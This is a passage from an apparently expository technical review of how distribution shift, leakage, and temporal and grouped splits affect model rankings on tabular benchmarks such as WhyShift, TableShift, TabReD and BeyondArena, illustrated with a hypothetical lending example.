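| Public health insurance | Nebraska | Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Severity of road accident | California | Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 | New York, 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
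| Income | Mostly younger people | Mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Concept shift dominates in every move between places. Over all 169 pairs of source and target, Liu and colleagues report that it caused more than half of the drop in 87% of cases. (They describe these as pairs with a drop of more than 8 points, but 169 appears to be the number of all natural pairs in the benchmark, at least one of which has a smaller drop.)

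Source accuracy predicted target accuracy well only on the two splits where covariate shift dominated. The researchers created one of these, the age split, artificially by resampling. Among the other five, the taxi split had both the largest share of concept shift and the highest R², so a larger share did not mean a weaker relationship. With only seven splits, the most one can conclude is that the relationship was weak under strong concept shift and strong otherwise.

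The ranking of the algorithms also varied between splits, most clearly on the income and change-of-address tasks, where concept shift was strong. Even for the same task and training state, the ranking differed between target states. DRO methods were competitive on the taxi, change-of-address and age splits but fell behind on the rest. Tree ensembles were competitive on six of the seven splits. Their scores dropped as much as those of other models, so Liu and colleagues attribute their good target scores to a better fit to the source data.

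A missing column may partly explain the concept shift between California and Puerto Rico. The largest differences in p(y|x) were among educated people in professions such as management, finance, law and teaching. The researchers suspected that language played a part, since those jobs depend on communication and most Puerto Ricans speak Spanish. When they added a census column for English proficiency, XGBoost's drop shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. The same column made no significant difference between California and South Dakota, so a column that reduces the drop on one domain split may not help on another.

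A larger follow-up also found that the best method depends on the task. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, tested every move from one of 51 states or territories to another on three census tasks (7,650 pairs), with 261,000 model configurations. Their method writes each row out as text, has a language model turn the text into a list of numbers, and trains a small neural network on those numbers. Among the pairs where the winner led by more than one point, it beat every method that used the ordinary columns on 85% of pairs for income and 78% for change of address, but only 45% for public health insurance.

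Retraining the small network on 32 labelled rows from the target state raised these shares to 86%, 86% and 56%. On the insurance task, the gain averaged 5.4 points over the 500 worst pairs and 1.2 points over all 2,550. A lender entering a new region might improve its predictions more by retraining on 32 completed loans from there than by switching algorithms, but it would have to wait for those loans to come due.

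### Why the two benchmarks point to different shifts

TableShift links the gap to a change in the label distribution, while WhyShift attributes it mainly to concept shift. Some of this disagreement arises because WhyShift divides every performance drop between changes in p(x) and p(y|x), with no separate category for label shift.

The label-shift region in the loan table would support either paper's conclusion. The home model loses 25 points of accuracy there, and TableShift's measure would record the doubled default rate as a large label shift. In the shared set, where 45% of applicants have high incomes, the home model correctly classifies 73.5% of all applicants at the home repayment rates and 52.0% at the new ones. WhyShift's method would therefore count about 21 of the 25 lost points as concept shift.

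The studies also differ in how they measured concept shift. Gardner and colleagues trained a neural network on the source domain and compared its internal activations on inputs from the two domains. This method uses no labels from the OOD rows, so it would not detect the shift in the loan table's concept-shift region, where only the repayment rates change.

Gardner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between their measures of concept shift and covariate shift, and they suggest that covariate shift may drive whatever the label change leaves unexplained. But the two intensive-care tasks based on insurance type have values in the tens of billions on both measures, while no other task exceeds 14 million on either. Two outliers that large are enough to produce a correlation near 1. The researchers call these results exploratory, and the results give no reason to doubt that concept shift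 was present in TableShift's tasks.

The size of the drop also depends on which domains are used for training and testing. TableShift and WhyShift both include census income data. TableShift trains on nine regions and tests on New England, where the drop is 1.25 points. WhyShift trains on California alone and tests on Puerto Rico, where the drop is 10.3 points. TableShift's nine training regions cover a variety of local economies, some of which resemble New England's.

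TableShift also splits by personal attributes such as race and disability. Liu and colleagues found little concept shift in several earlier benchmarks that split people by sex and race. They measured it by relative regret, the percentage by which the source model's errors on the target rows exceed those of the best model trained for those rows. In the loan table, the home model's regret is 0% under covariate shift, where both models have a 34% error rate, and 40% under concept shift, where its error rate is 35% and the best model's is 25%. Liu and colleagues found small regret when a model trained on the largest demographic group was tested on the smallest, and larger regret for most moves between places.

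The two findings are therefore compatible. A change in the label rate is a good warning that accuracy will drop, and a lender can detect it with only a few outcomes from the new domain. To find out whether the model's rule is out of date, the lender has to compare outcomes for similar applicants, as WhyShift does. TableShift's measures can't make that comparison.

### Foundation models on three TableShift tasks

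Both benchmarks predate the current tabular foundation models. Zeng and colleagues tried the first TabPFN, with 1,024 labelled source rows as context. In July 2026, Loza and colleagues tested nine newer models, including four versions of TabPFN and two of TabICL, on HELOC, voting and blood lead. The OOD ROC-AUC was usually lower than the in-distribution score, by between 0.003 and 0.060.

In ROC-AUC, blood lead had the largest drops, HELOC intermediate ones and voting the smallest. In accuracy, HELOC's drop was more than four times that of blood lead. This reversal would be expected if much of HELOC's accuracy gap came from the higher default rate in the held-out group, since a change in the label rate alone does not affect ROC-AUC. Loza and colleagues conclude that their results support label shift as a main cause of degradation, but this is hard to reconcile with HELOC, their label-shift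 task, having smaller ROC-AUC drops than blood lead.

On HELOC, TabICL and TabICLv2 had the highest OOD scores despite middling ID scores, while Mitra, a model pretrained partly on tables generated by decision trees, had the largest drop. This apparent ranking reversal could be due to noise in the ID scores, which all lie between 0.70 and 0.74. The ID test set has only 278 rows, about 71 of them defaulters, so an AUC of 0.72 has a standard error of nearly 0.04, as large as the whole range. The differences between models are somewhat more certain than that because all the models were tested on the same rows, but another 278 borrowers could easily have put TabICL first or last. Loza and colleagues repeated the runs with five random seeds, which doesn't reduce this uncertainty because the test rows stay the same. The 6,914 OOD rows give a standard error of about 0.006, so the OOD order is much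 more reliable than the ID order.

The study's voting table has 70,038 rows and TableShift's has 8,280, so its voting scores aren't comparable with the older ones. The study also compares models pretrained on real tables with models pretrained on artificial ones. This comparison is unreliable because the study lists TabPFN and Google's TabFM as trained on real data but elsewhere describes the training data of TabFM and the first version of TabPFN as artificial.

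Loza and colleagues included no boosted trees, but *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) reports results for both TabPFN and XGBoost on census income data from Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan. Each state served once as the training state and once as the test state, both within states and in transfers between them. Within states, TabPFN's average score (the mean group accuracy, defined below) was 79.6% and XGBoost's was 79.1%. After a transfer, both scored 78.2%. TabPFN's lead disappeared, but a half-point difference over three states is weak evidence.

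Drift-Resilient TabPFN is one attempt to prepare a foundation model for shift. It was pretrained on artificial tables in which the data-generating process changes over time. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on their 14 datasets, which include splits by hospital, US state and education. It did not close the gap, and shift still harmed it on every dataset where shift had harmed the standard model.

### Mean and worst-group scores

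An OOD score is an average over the held-out rows, so it can hide a group for which the model fails. Kim and colleagues studied subpopulation shift, in which the training and test data contain the same groups in different proportions. They formed four groups by combining a yes-or-no attribute with the yes-or-no target. In the loan table, these would be high-income repayers, high-income defaulters, low-income repayers and low-income defaulters.

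Mean group accuracy is the unweighted average of the four group accuracies, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four. The home model is right about all the repayers and none of the defaulters, so its mean group accuracy is 50% and its worst-group accuracy is 0%.

These are some of the averages that Kim and colleagues report over five public tables:

| Method | Type | Mean group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
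|---|---|---|---|
| DR-TFM (GR) | Adapted TabPFN, the researchers' own | 79.3% | 72.6% |
| TabFM | Foundation model | 74.2% | 48.5% |
| TabPFN | Foundation model | 73.8% | 47.9% |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 72.9% | 46.0% |
| GEORGE | Robust training | 72.7% | 62.9% |
| LSR | Robust training | 70.8% | 51.7% |
| BPA | Robust training | 62.0% | 52.1% |

GEORGE, which clusters the rows of each class and trains for the cluster with the highest error, has the same mean accuracy as XGBoost, but its worst-group accuracy is 17 points higher. BPA has the lowest mean accuracy in the comparison, but its worst-group accuracy is higher than that of every foundation model that the researchers had not adapted for robustness. A lender who ranked the methods by worst-group accuracy instead of mean accuracy would move BPA from last place to above TabPFN.

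Averages over tables can mislead here too, because GEORGE's advantage does not hold on every table. On a table of taxi rides, XGBoost was ahead of GEORGE by 12 points on the mean and by 5 on the worst group. Rankings also reversed under a real change of place, in the transfers between the three states, where LSR, which gives more weight to rows from sparse regions, was 3.3 points behind TabPFN on the mean but 1.1 points ahead on the worst group.

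DR-TFM retrains only 0.016% of TabPFN's pretrained weights, those that control how much attention each labelled row gets when the model predicts a new row, to reduce the error on the worst estimated group. It had the best results on both measures over the five tables. On the transfer from Massachusetts to Michigan, however, the version in the table had a worst-group accuracy of 66.4%, against 71.9% for the unadapted TabPFN.

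Because the groups are defined partly by the target, a method can raise its worst-group accuracy just by predicting the rarer outcome more often. Ordinary models fitted to a table with few defaulters rarely predict "default", so defaulters become the worst group. Moving the cut-off may therefore give any model some of the improvement that robust training gives, and a comparison with XGBoost at an adjusted cut-off would show how much.

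## Test sets from later dates and unseen entities

Many tables record when each row was created, or which customer, patient or machine it belongs to. Temporal splits use the dates to keep the test period out of the training data, and grouped splits use the identifiers to keep out the test customers, patients or machines.

### How a random split leaks

Leakage means that the training data contain information about the test rows that the model would not have in real use. Suppose a customer has five loans in a lender's table, and the lender randomly selects a tenth of the rows as the test set. If one of those loans is in the test set, the chance that at least one of the other four is in the training set is about 1 − 0.1⁴, or 99.99%. A flexible model can match the test loan to the customer's other loans through a combination of columns, such as birth year, postcode and employer, and predict the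 same outcome. Its score then partly reflects how well it has memorised customers, which does not help it predict outcomes for new ones.

Dates can leak in the same way. If a factory closes and defaults jump among loans made in June, a random split puts most of the June loans in the training set, and the model can learn that June loans are risky as long as some column reveals the date, such as that day's interest rate. But the lender had no June outcomes when it was deciding on the June applications.

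In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2025) examined 100 tables from academic benchmarks and found leaks in 11, including well-known tables on electricity prices and bike rentals. The leaks came from data preparation errors, near-duplicate rows and unsuitable splits. Of the tables without these problems, 53 held data collected over time, but only 15 of those had the timestamps needed for a temporal split. For the other 38, nobody can now check how much a random split overstates the models' performance.

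### Matching the split to the use

Information that is a leak for one user can be legitimate for another. *Beyond IID* illustrates this with two analysts, Alice and Bob, who have the same table of transactions. Alice wants to find fraud among past transactions so that investigators can follow it up. Bob wants to stop fraud as it happens, so his model has to classify future transactions.

Alice's task is like auditing loans already on the books, so she should use a random split. Her model is allowed to use what it learns about particular days, and a temporal split would understate how well it does for her purpose. Bob's task is like deciding on new loan applications, so he needs a temporal split. A random split would overstate how well his model will do, especially if it is good at exploiting dates.

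The test period should be as long as the model will be in use before it is retrained. A lender that retrains its model every three months should test on three months of later loans. It should also leave a gap between the training and test periods, because the most recent loans haven't come due yet and so can't be used for training. Every feature must contain only what the lender knew on the day of the application.

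Prediction on a temporal table differs from forecasting, where someone predicting June sales in January has only the information available in January. A loan model fitted in January and used in June receives each June applicant's income and debts, but applies a rule learned five months earlier.

In some grouped tables, all rows of an entity share one label, such as whether a customer is a fraudster, and the model predicts it from all the customer's transactions together. In others, each row has its own label, and the aim is to predict for an entity the model has never seen, such as a new hospital. Splitting by date doesn't replace splitting by entity, or vice versa. After a temporal split, many customers in the test set may still have earlier loans in the training set. That is fine if the lender mostly serves returning customers, but not if it is expanding to new ones.

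### The same tables, split at random and by date

Rubachev and colleagues built the TabReD benchmark from eight industrial tables whose rows have dates. Four come from the prediction competition site Kaggle and cover Moscow house prices, discount offers, home insurance and loan defaults. The other four come from production systems at a large technology company and are used to predict restaurant cooking times, grocery delivery times, car travel times and the weather. The tables have between 103 and 986 columns, whereas most academic tables have fewer than 60. The researchers used at most about 420,000 rows from each table. They trained models on the earliest rows, tuned them on later ones and tested them on the latest.

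On these temporal splits, an ensemble of MLP-PLR networks had the best average rank (2.4), followed by XGBoost (2.9), LightGBM (3.1) and CatBoost (3.4). MLP-PLR is an MLP that first turns each numerical input into a short vector. Most of the more elaborate networks did no better than a plain MLP (5.0).

To isolate the effect of the split, the researchers then shuffled the rows and divided them at random into parts of the same sizes. In another test they kept the temporal split but used only the 20 most important columns. The table shows how much better or worse each method did than a plain MLP, as an average percentage over the eight datasets. The first column of numbers comes from an older academic benchmark.

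| Method | Academic benchmark | TabReD, random split | TabReD, temporal split | TabReD, temporal split, 20 columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | +2.21 | +2.02 | +0.91 | +0.97 |
| MLP-PLR ensemble | +2.47 | +0.96 | +1.28 | +0.98 |
| MLP-PLR | +1.68 | +0.47 | +0.61 | +0.69 |
| MLP ensemble | +0.68 | +0.28 | +0.67 | +0.52 |
| TabR | +1.34 | +0.60 | −2.78 | +1.09 |
| MLP with augmentation and reconstruction | +1.30 | −0.47 | −1.98 | −0.13 |

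XGBoost's lead over the MLP fell from 2.02% on the random split to 0.91% on the temporal split. Of the seven methods (counting the plain MLP), XGBoost ranked first on the random split and second to the MLP-PLR ensemble on the temporal split. Its lead narrowed on most of the eight tables, and it lost ground to MLP-PLR on six of them. The number of columns doesn't seem to matter, because XGBoost's lead was almost the same with 20 columns as with all of them.

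Rubachev and colleagues suggest two explanations. Boosted trees may cope worse with change over time, or they may be better at exploiting the leaks that a random split creates. Either way, a random split overstates XGBoost's advantage for someone like Bob.

TabR, which looks up similar training rows for each prediction, moved further than any other method, from third place to last. Its result needs more care than XGBoost's. Its good showing on the random split came mostly from the weather table, where a random split presumably leaves readings from nearby hours in the training set. On the temporal split, TabR was worse than the plain MLP on seven tables. Six of those losses were under 1.3%, but on the house-price table its error was 12% higher. Without that table, TabR would be level with the MLP or slightly ahead. (Averaging the paper's published scores gives −1.3% for TabR, not −2.78%, and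 the reason for the difference isn't clear.)

TabR also recovered when the researchers kept the temporal split and removed most of the columns, so the passage of time can't be the whole cause of its poor score. Hundreds of columns, many of them noisy or redundant, make it harder to find training rows that are similar in ways that matter. A lender with a short table of carefully chosen columns might find TabR competitive even on next year's applicants.

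Temporal shift differed across datasets. Rubachev and colleagues used disagreement within an ensemble of MLPs as a rough measure of how unfamiliar the rows were. On the insurance and house-price tables, disagreement and errors both grew with time. Errors in predicted cooking times peaked at certain times of day. On the loan table, errors fell as the rows became less familiar, possibly because later outcomes were easier to predict, though a model trained on more recent loans might still have done better.

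Deep CORAL trains a network to represent different time periods in a similar way, and DFR adjusts a trained network using the most recent training rows. Both are meant to reduce the effects of shift, but neither beat the plain MLP on average, which agrees with what Gardner and colleagues found for domain splits.

TabReD has one temporal split per table. It evaluates each method with 15 random seeds, but this doesn't show how the results would change in a different test period. In the cooking-time table, the validation and test rows together cover about two weeks, from 21 December 2023 to the first days of January. A method that does well there may be good at predicting cooking times for New Year's orders rather than for later orders in general.

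### BeyondArena

BeyondArena, first published in June 2026 and revised that November, is a benchmark of 142 tables, of which 103 have a random split, 21 a temporal split and 18 a grouped split. Its team chose them from 1,128 datasets. Most of the rest were duplicates, did not represent a real application or did not come from a prediction task.

The team split each table twice. The outer split separates training rows from test rows, and the inner split divides the training rows again so that the team can tune models without using the test rows.

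- **Random tables.** The outer split is three-fold cross-validation, in which each third of the rows serves once as the test set. The team repeated it 3 to 20 times, with more repeats for smaller tables. The inner split divides the training rows into eight random folds.
- **Grouped tables.** The procedure is the same, but all rows of an entity stay in one fold in both stages.
- **Temporal tables.** The team chose a test period to suit each application, usually some days or months, and then moved it back in time to get several test sets. It used only splits with at least half of the table as training data. For the inner split, it cut the training period into intervals and held out each interval in turn.

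(For tables with fewer than 500 training rows, the inner split is five-fold cross-validation repeated five times.)

Moving the test period back reduces the New Year problem, since several periods are less likely to share one holiday.

The benchmark compares 11 models. It uses three foundation models (TabPFN-2.6, TabICLv2 and TabDPT) unchanged. The other eight are linear models, tree ensembles and neural networks, each run with default settings, with 25 tuned configurations, and with an ensemble of those configurations. The tuned and ensembled RealMLP had the highest Elo, 1283, followed by TabPFN-2.6 with 1224, a gap that means RealMLP wins about 58% of the time. TabPFN-2.6 ranks first on improvability (lower is better), which takes the size of each win into account, with 9.6%, followed by TabICLv2 with 9.8% and RealMLP with 10.3%.

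RealMLP leads because of tuning. Its Elo was only 1056 with default settings. Tuning and ensembling RealMLP took about 1,300 seconds per 1,000 training rows, compared with 25 seconds for TabPFN-2.6.

The leading method depends on the kind of table. The last column shows how many of the 351 pairs of methods differ by more than chance would explain.

| Tables | Number | Highest-ranked method | Pairs that clearly differ |
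|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 103 | TabICLv2 | 75.5% |
| Temporal split | 21 | RealMLP, tuned and ensembled | 43.9% |
| Grouped split | 18 | RealMLP, tuned and ensembled | 5.1% |
| Under 1,000 training rows | 52 | TabICLv2 | 46.4% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 38 | TabPFN-2.6 | 61.0% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 30 | RealMLP, tuned and ensembled | 55.8% |
| Over 100,000 | 22 | RealMLP, tuned and ensembled | 55.8% |

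Foundation models led on random splits, while RealMLP led on temporal and grouped splits. The grouped ranking is very uncertain because only 18 of the 351 pairs of models could be told apart. RealMLP also led on large tables, which matters for the temporal result.

The team also tested the effect of using the wrong outer split. It split two grouped tables at random and ran six of the models on both versions. One table, musk, describes the shapes that molecules can take, with several rows per molecule. With a random split, almost every model had an error near zero on it. The other table, on algorithm running times, also became much easier.

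The rankings also changed. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Without ties, the share of model pairs that change order is (1 − τ)/2. τ was 0.60 for musk, so about a fifth of the pairs changed order, and 0.49 for the running-time table, where about a quarter did. The team picked these tables as examples, so they don't show how large the effect is on a typical grouped table.

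### Choosing the validation rows

A fair comparison needs correct validation rows as well as a correct test set, because researchers use validation rows to choose settings for most models and to decide when to stop training. If the validation rows leak, researchers may choose settings that work only because of the leak.

Suppose the lender is comparing LightGBM with a random forest for next quarter's applicants. LightGBM has two possible settings, and the random forest scores 82% on those applicants whatever its settings.

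| LightGBM setting | Random validation rows | Later validation rows | Next quarter's applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large trees | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| Small trees | 86% | 83% | 83% |

The large trees do well on random validation rows because they can identify individual customers, most of whom have other loans in the training set. If the lender tunes on random rows, it therefore chooses the large trees, and LightGBM loses to the random forest by two points on the test set. Tuning on later rows leads the lender to choose the small trees instead, and LightGBM wins by one point on the same test set.

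BeyondArena tuned a linear model, LightGBM and ExtraTrees (a relative of the random forest) on its temporal and grouped tables, once with random validation rows and once with validation rows that matched the outer split. Matched rows gave better results on average for every method, with large gains for the linear model and LightGBM and almost none for ExtraTrees. The overall order of the three models stayed the same, but some finer comparisons changed. A tuned and ensembled ExtraTrees beat LightGBM with default settings when the validation rows were random, but lost to it when they matched the outer split.

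Even with default settings, LightGBM depends on validation rows because it adds trees until its error on them stops falling. If the same customers appear in the training and validation rows, that error can keep falling while the model is only memorising them, so training stops too late.

BeyondArena's foundation models don't have this problem, because BeyondArena didn't tune them and gave them all the training rows as context. Random validation rows would have weakened some of the tuned models but not the foundation models. A benchmark that uses random validation rows on temporal or grouped tables therefore probably makes foundation models look too strong relative to tuned models. However, the test covered only three models and one outer split per table, and it left out RealMLP, the model that leads on these tables.

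Even a validation set with no leakage can be too small or too noisy. On random tables with at most 500 training rows, the team found that repeated five-fold cross-validation gave better test scores than a single round of eight folds for all four models tested, and RealMLP gained the most. Differences in validation can therefore change the gaps between models even without any shift.

Benchmarks can avoid leaks in temporal tables in more than one reasonable way. TabReD holds out the block of rows just before the test period, which imitates real use. But the newest rows are then used for tuning instead of training, so the model learns from older data than it needs to. A single block may also be unusual, like the week before New Year. BeyondArena trains one model per held-out interval and averages their predictions, so every training row contributes. However, most of these models train on some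 rows that are later than their validation rows, which is impossible in practice.

A lender could also tune on the last block and then refit the model with the chosen settings on all the rows, including that block. The refit has no validation rows for deciding when to stop, so the lender has to reuse the number of training rounds from the tuning stage. BeyondArena describes the best combination of stopping, tuning and refitting as an open question.

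### When table size looks like shift

*TabPFN-3.5* (September 2026), Prior Labs' report on its latest TabPFN model, summarised BeyondArena as showing that even the best foundation models fall behind tuned conventional models on temporal and grouped splits. BeyondArena's November revision doesn't show that distribution shift alone explains this gap, because its temporal tables also tend to be larger. Of the 21 temporal tables, 12 have more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 10 of the other 121.

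Part of the problem is how the benchmark fills in missing scores. The team ran TabPFN-2.6 and TabDPT only on tables with up to 100,000 training rows. For larger tables, it gave them the score of a random forest with default settings, which came 24th of 27 on the overall leaderboard. TabPFN-2.6's score on more than half of the temporal tables is therefore the random forest's score.

The November revision includes a regression that separates the effect of table size from that of distribution shift without using these filled-in scores. For each table, the team took the best rank of any foundation model among 28 entries, including the newer TabPFN-3. It then estimated how many places the best foundation model loses on tables with a given property, both considering that property alone and holding seven others fixed.

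| Property | Places lost, on its own | Places lost, others held fixed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100,000 training rows | 9.3 | 8.0 | 4.7 to 11.3 |
| Grouped split | 6.4 | 5.9 | 3.2 to 8.7 |
| Temporal split | 3.8 | 0.2 | −2.8 to 3.1 |
| Categorical column with over 50 values | 4.2 | 1.9 | −1.0 to 4.7 |
| Over 100 columns | 2.4 | −0.6 | −2.3 to 1.1 |

Looked at on its own, a temporal split costs the best foundation model nearly four places. With size held fixed, the cost almost disappears. A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that large tables cost eight places and temporal splits cost nothing. Since 57% of temporal tables are large and only 8% of the others are, temporal tables would still look worse by about

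8 × (0.57 − 0.08) ≈ 3.9 places

which is very close to the 3.8 that the team observed. The size of the tables alone could produce the apparent weakness under temporal shift.

Temporal shift could still hurt foundation models. Only nine temporal tables have 100,000 training rows or fewer, and the confidence interval allows a loss of three places in the ranking. The revised abstract also keeps the broader claim that traditional models dominate on non-random tables.

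Table size, however, explains little of the grouped result. Four of the 18 grouped tables (22%) are large, compared with 15% of the other tables. Holding size fixed barely changes the estimate, and the foundation models still drop 5.6 places when the regression uses only tables with up to 100,000 training rows. New entities seem to be a real difficulty for the foundation models in that analysis.

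Prior Labs' TabPFN-3.5 ranked first overall on BeyondArena, but tuned and ensembled MLPs were ahead of it on the temporal, grouped and large tables. On temporal and grouped tables with up to 100,000 rows, it matched the best baselines. Prior Labs notes that size is confounded with the temporal subset and, to a lesser extent, with the grouped one.

Size does not convincingly explain the improvement on grouped tables, given the regression. Two other changes may have contributed. Prior Labs adjusted the artificial tables used for pretraining so that more of them had test rows from a different group. It also gave TabPFN the column that identifies each entity on grouped tables where every row has its own label, whereas BeyondArena's standard procedure removes that column. In BeyondArena's tests, removing the column helped most models, but TabPFN-2.6 did considerably better with it. The gain may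 come from a better model, the extra column or both.

"Matched" is also imprecise with so few tables, and Prior Labs itself warns that the confidence intervals are wide for the smaller subsets. The company sells the model, and several members of the BeyondArena team work there, although the earlier TabPFN did poorly on their benchmark.

Temporally split tables differ from randomly split ones in size, number of columns and subject, so comparing results across them always leaves some doubt about what caused a difference. TabReD avoids this by splitting the same rows in two ways, so table size can't explain why XGBoost's lead shrank. But TabReD includes no foundation models, and BeyondArena made this kind of comparison only for its two grouped examples. Running TabPFN and TabICL on the same temporal tables with both a random and a temporal split would show much more directly how well they handle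 changes over time.

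## Why a shifted split reorders models

A shifted split can reorder models by making some kinds of row more common in the test set or removing some kinds from the training set. Most constructed splits do both, and the two effects can favour different models.

### Changing the mix of easy and hard rows

Suppose the lender's applicants are either easy to predict, because they have steady jobs, or hard, because their income varies from month to month. Model A correctly predicts 95% of the easy applicants and 55% of the hard ones. Model B correctly predicts 92% of the easy applicants and 65% of the hard ones. If h is the share of hard applicants in the test set, the accuracy of A is 0.95 − 0.40h and the accuracy of B is 0.92 − 0.27h.

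| Share of hard applicants | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.893 |
| 23% | 0.858 | 0.858 |
| 50% | 0.750 | 0.785 |

A leads on a random test set with 10% hard applicants, and B leads on a shifted one with 50%. Neither model has changed, and both trained on applicants of both kinds. They cross where A's lead on the easy rows, 0.03, balances B's lead on the hard rows, 0.10:

h = 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.10) ≈ 23%

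This kind of reversal can happen only if each model is better on one of the groups, since no mix could put B in front if A led on both. A small lead on the common rows is also easy to overturn. If A led by half a point on the easy applicants, B would overtake it once about 5% of the applicants were hard.

The age split by Liu and colleagues is a real example of pure reweighting. They took only Californians, drew 80% of the training data from people aged up to about 25, and reversed the proportions in the target data. XGBoost's accuracy fell by 11.2 points. If its accuracy within each age group stayed the same, that drop is 0.6 times the difference between the groups, so XGBoost must have been about 19 points more accurate for the younger group. The model ranking mostly stayed the same, presumably because few models ranked differently on the two age groups.

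### Predicting outside the training range

Models trained without a certain kind of row have to extrapolate to it, and different models extrapolate differently. Suppose the lender predicts the amount an applicant will repay from income alone. Incomes in the training set run from 20,000 to 80,000 dollars, and everyone repays 10% of their income, so the amounts run from 2,000 to 8,000. A new applicant earns 120,000. The training rows are consistent with this person repaying 12,000, if the trend continues, or 8,000, if the lender caps its loans there.

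| Model | Prediction | Error if the trend continues | Error if it levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 12,000 | 0 | 4,000 |
| Decision tree whose last leaf covers 75,000 to 80,000 | 7,750 | 4,250 | 250 |
| Spline model with half its slope in a linear term | 10,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Average of the most similar applicants | 7,900 | 4,100 | 100 |

No model is best in both cases. The ranking on rows outside the training range depends on how closely each model's extrapolation matches the true relationship, which can't be determined from the training rows.

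Trees predict a constant beyond their last split on income, so an applicant richer than anyone in the training data gets the same prediction as an otherwise identical applicant at the top of its income range. Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees*, add that such trees often become overconfident under shift. They put a Gaussian process, a smooth model that also estimates its own uncertainty, in each leaf and use it when a row falls outside the leaf's training data. Random forests cannot predict above the largest training target, but boosted trees can, although Cheng and colleagues describe them as unable to. If high income adds 1,000 dollars and low debt adds another 1,000, a boosted model can add both for an applicant who has both, even if nobody in the training data does.

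The spline model in *Rethinking GA2Ms* combines the other two behaviours. Its curves stay at their last value beyond the training range, while a linear term for each column continues at the same slope. Rows inside the range provide little information about how to divide the slope between the curves and the linear term, but that division determines the prediction outside the range.

That paper, however, tested holes inside the data, where a model has to bridge a gap. A tree's prediction jumps somewhere in the gap, while a curve can cross it gradually. The paper also gives another reason for the spline model's smaller average drop. A combination of columns can have a hole even when no single column does. For example, a table may have no applicant with a middling income, middling debt and ten years in the same job, but plenty of applicants with each of these separately. A model that adds up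 the effects of single columns and pairs can learn each effect from those applicants.

This only helps if the true effects add up in that way. On kin8nm, a table about a simulated robot arm, the spline model's R² was far below LightGBM's on random rows (0.61 against 0.82) and fell further behind on the held-out region (0.12 against 0.47). The paper attributes the spline model's advantage to smoothness, but the smoothness penalty had zero weight in its experiments. The advantage probably comes mostly from the linear terms and the coarsest curves, which have only four adjustable points.

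A standard MLP usually uses the ReLU activation function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. This makes its predictions piecewise linear, so they follow a straight line far enough from the training data. There are no training rows there to constrain the slope, so two copies trained with different random seeds can disagree widely. Networks that first turn each column into a short vector may level off or oscillate instead, depending on how they compute the vector.

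Foundation models are harder to characterise. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) cites work showing that their predictions can be understood as a soft form of nearest neighbours with a learned distance measure. The model weights every training row by its similarity to the new row and averages their targets. Because the weights are positive and add up to one, the average cannot exceed the largest training target. Loza and colleagues also describe the final step of TabPFN v3 as soft nearest-neighbour retrieval, but only for classification.

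For regression, TabPFN is better described as approximate Bayesian inference, the view taken in *TabPFN* (2025), a paper that explains the model to statisticians. TabPFN's pretraining tables act as prior beliefs about how data behave, so the model should continue a trend if trends in similar pretraining tables continued. The same paper found that TabPFN sometimes beats specialised methods for prediction under covariate shift.

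Cheng and colleagues' tests on the largest answers to maths problems show how much scores can differ between model families. The table gives the median R² over 100 problems for methods whose scores have not been given yet. TabPFN v2.5 had a median R² of 0.76.

| Method | Median R² on the largest answers |
|---|---|
| Quadratic formula | 0.94 |
| Log-linear formula | 0.53 |
| TabPFN v2 | −1.34 |
| Largest training answer, for every row | −1.67 |
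| LightGBM | −3.35 |
| Average of the 5 nearest rows | −4.03 |
| Random forest | −4.30 |
| RealMLP | −4.35 |
| CatBoost | −5.22 |

Always predicting the largest target value in the training data beat LightGBM, CatBoost and the random forest, which average several training targets and so predict lower values. RealMLP did no better than these tree models. The quadratic model did so well because many of the problems multiply two numbers together, which its formula can already represent. It would not have that advantage on a table of loan defaults.

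Adding more rows of the same kind doesn't fix this. As the number of sampled rows went from 32 to 2,048, TabPFN v2.5's share of exact answers rose from 16% to 62% on random rows. On the largest answers, it rose from 3% to a peak of 10.5% at 512 rows, then fell to 8.2%.

### A two-by-two design that separates the causes

To find out how much of a reversal comes from the mix of test rows and how much from missing training rows, a researcher can train each model twice and test it twice:

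1. Choose the kind of row to hold out, by any rule.
2. Set aside a random test set from the whole table, and a shifted test set with more rows of the chosen kind. All the other rows form the full training set.
3. Remove the remaining rows of the chosen kind from a copy of the training set. This is the cut training set.
4. Train every model on both training sets and score it on both test sets.

Suppose the lender holds out the applicants with varying incomes when comparing models A and B. Without these applicants in training, A's accuracy on them falls from 55% to 45% and B's from 65% to 35%, so A now ranks above B.

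| Training set | Random test set (10% hard) | Shifted test set (50% hard) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | A 91.0%, B 89.3% | A 75.0%, B 78.5% |
| Cut | A 90.0%, B 86.3% | A 70.0%, B 63.5% |

With the full training set, B overtakes A on the shifted test set, again because of reweighting. With the cut training set, A is ahead on both test sets. B drops 25.8 points in total, from 89.3% to 63.5%, with 10.8 points due to the harder mix and 15 to the missing training rows. A drops 21 points, with 16 due to the harder mix and 5 to the missing rows.

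The lender should choose B if its table already includes applicants with varying incomes and it expects more such applicants, and A if it has never lent to such people. A benchmark that reported only the top-left and bottom-right cells would show A winning both times and omit the evidence for B.

A third training set, with the same number of rows removed at random, would control for the smaller size of the cut training set. The effect of table size alone can look like an effect of shift, as it did in BeyondArena.

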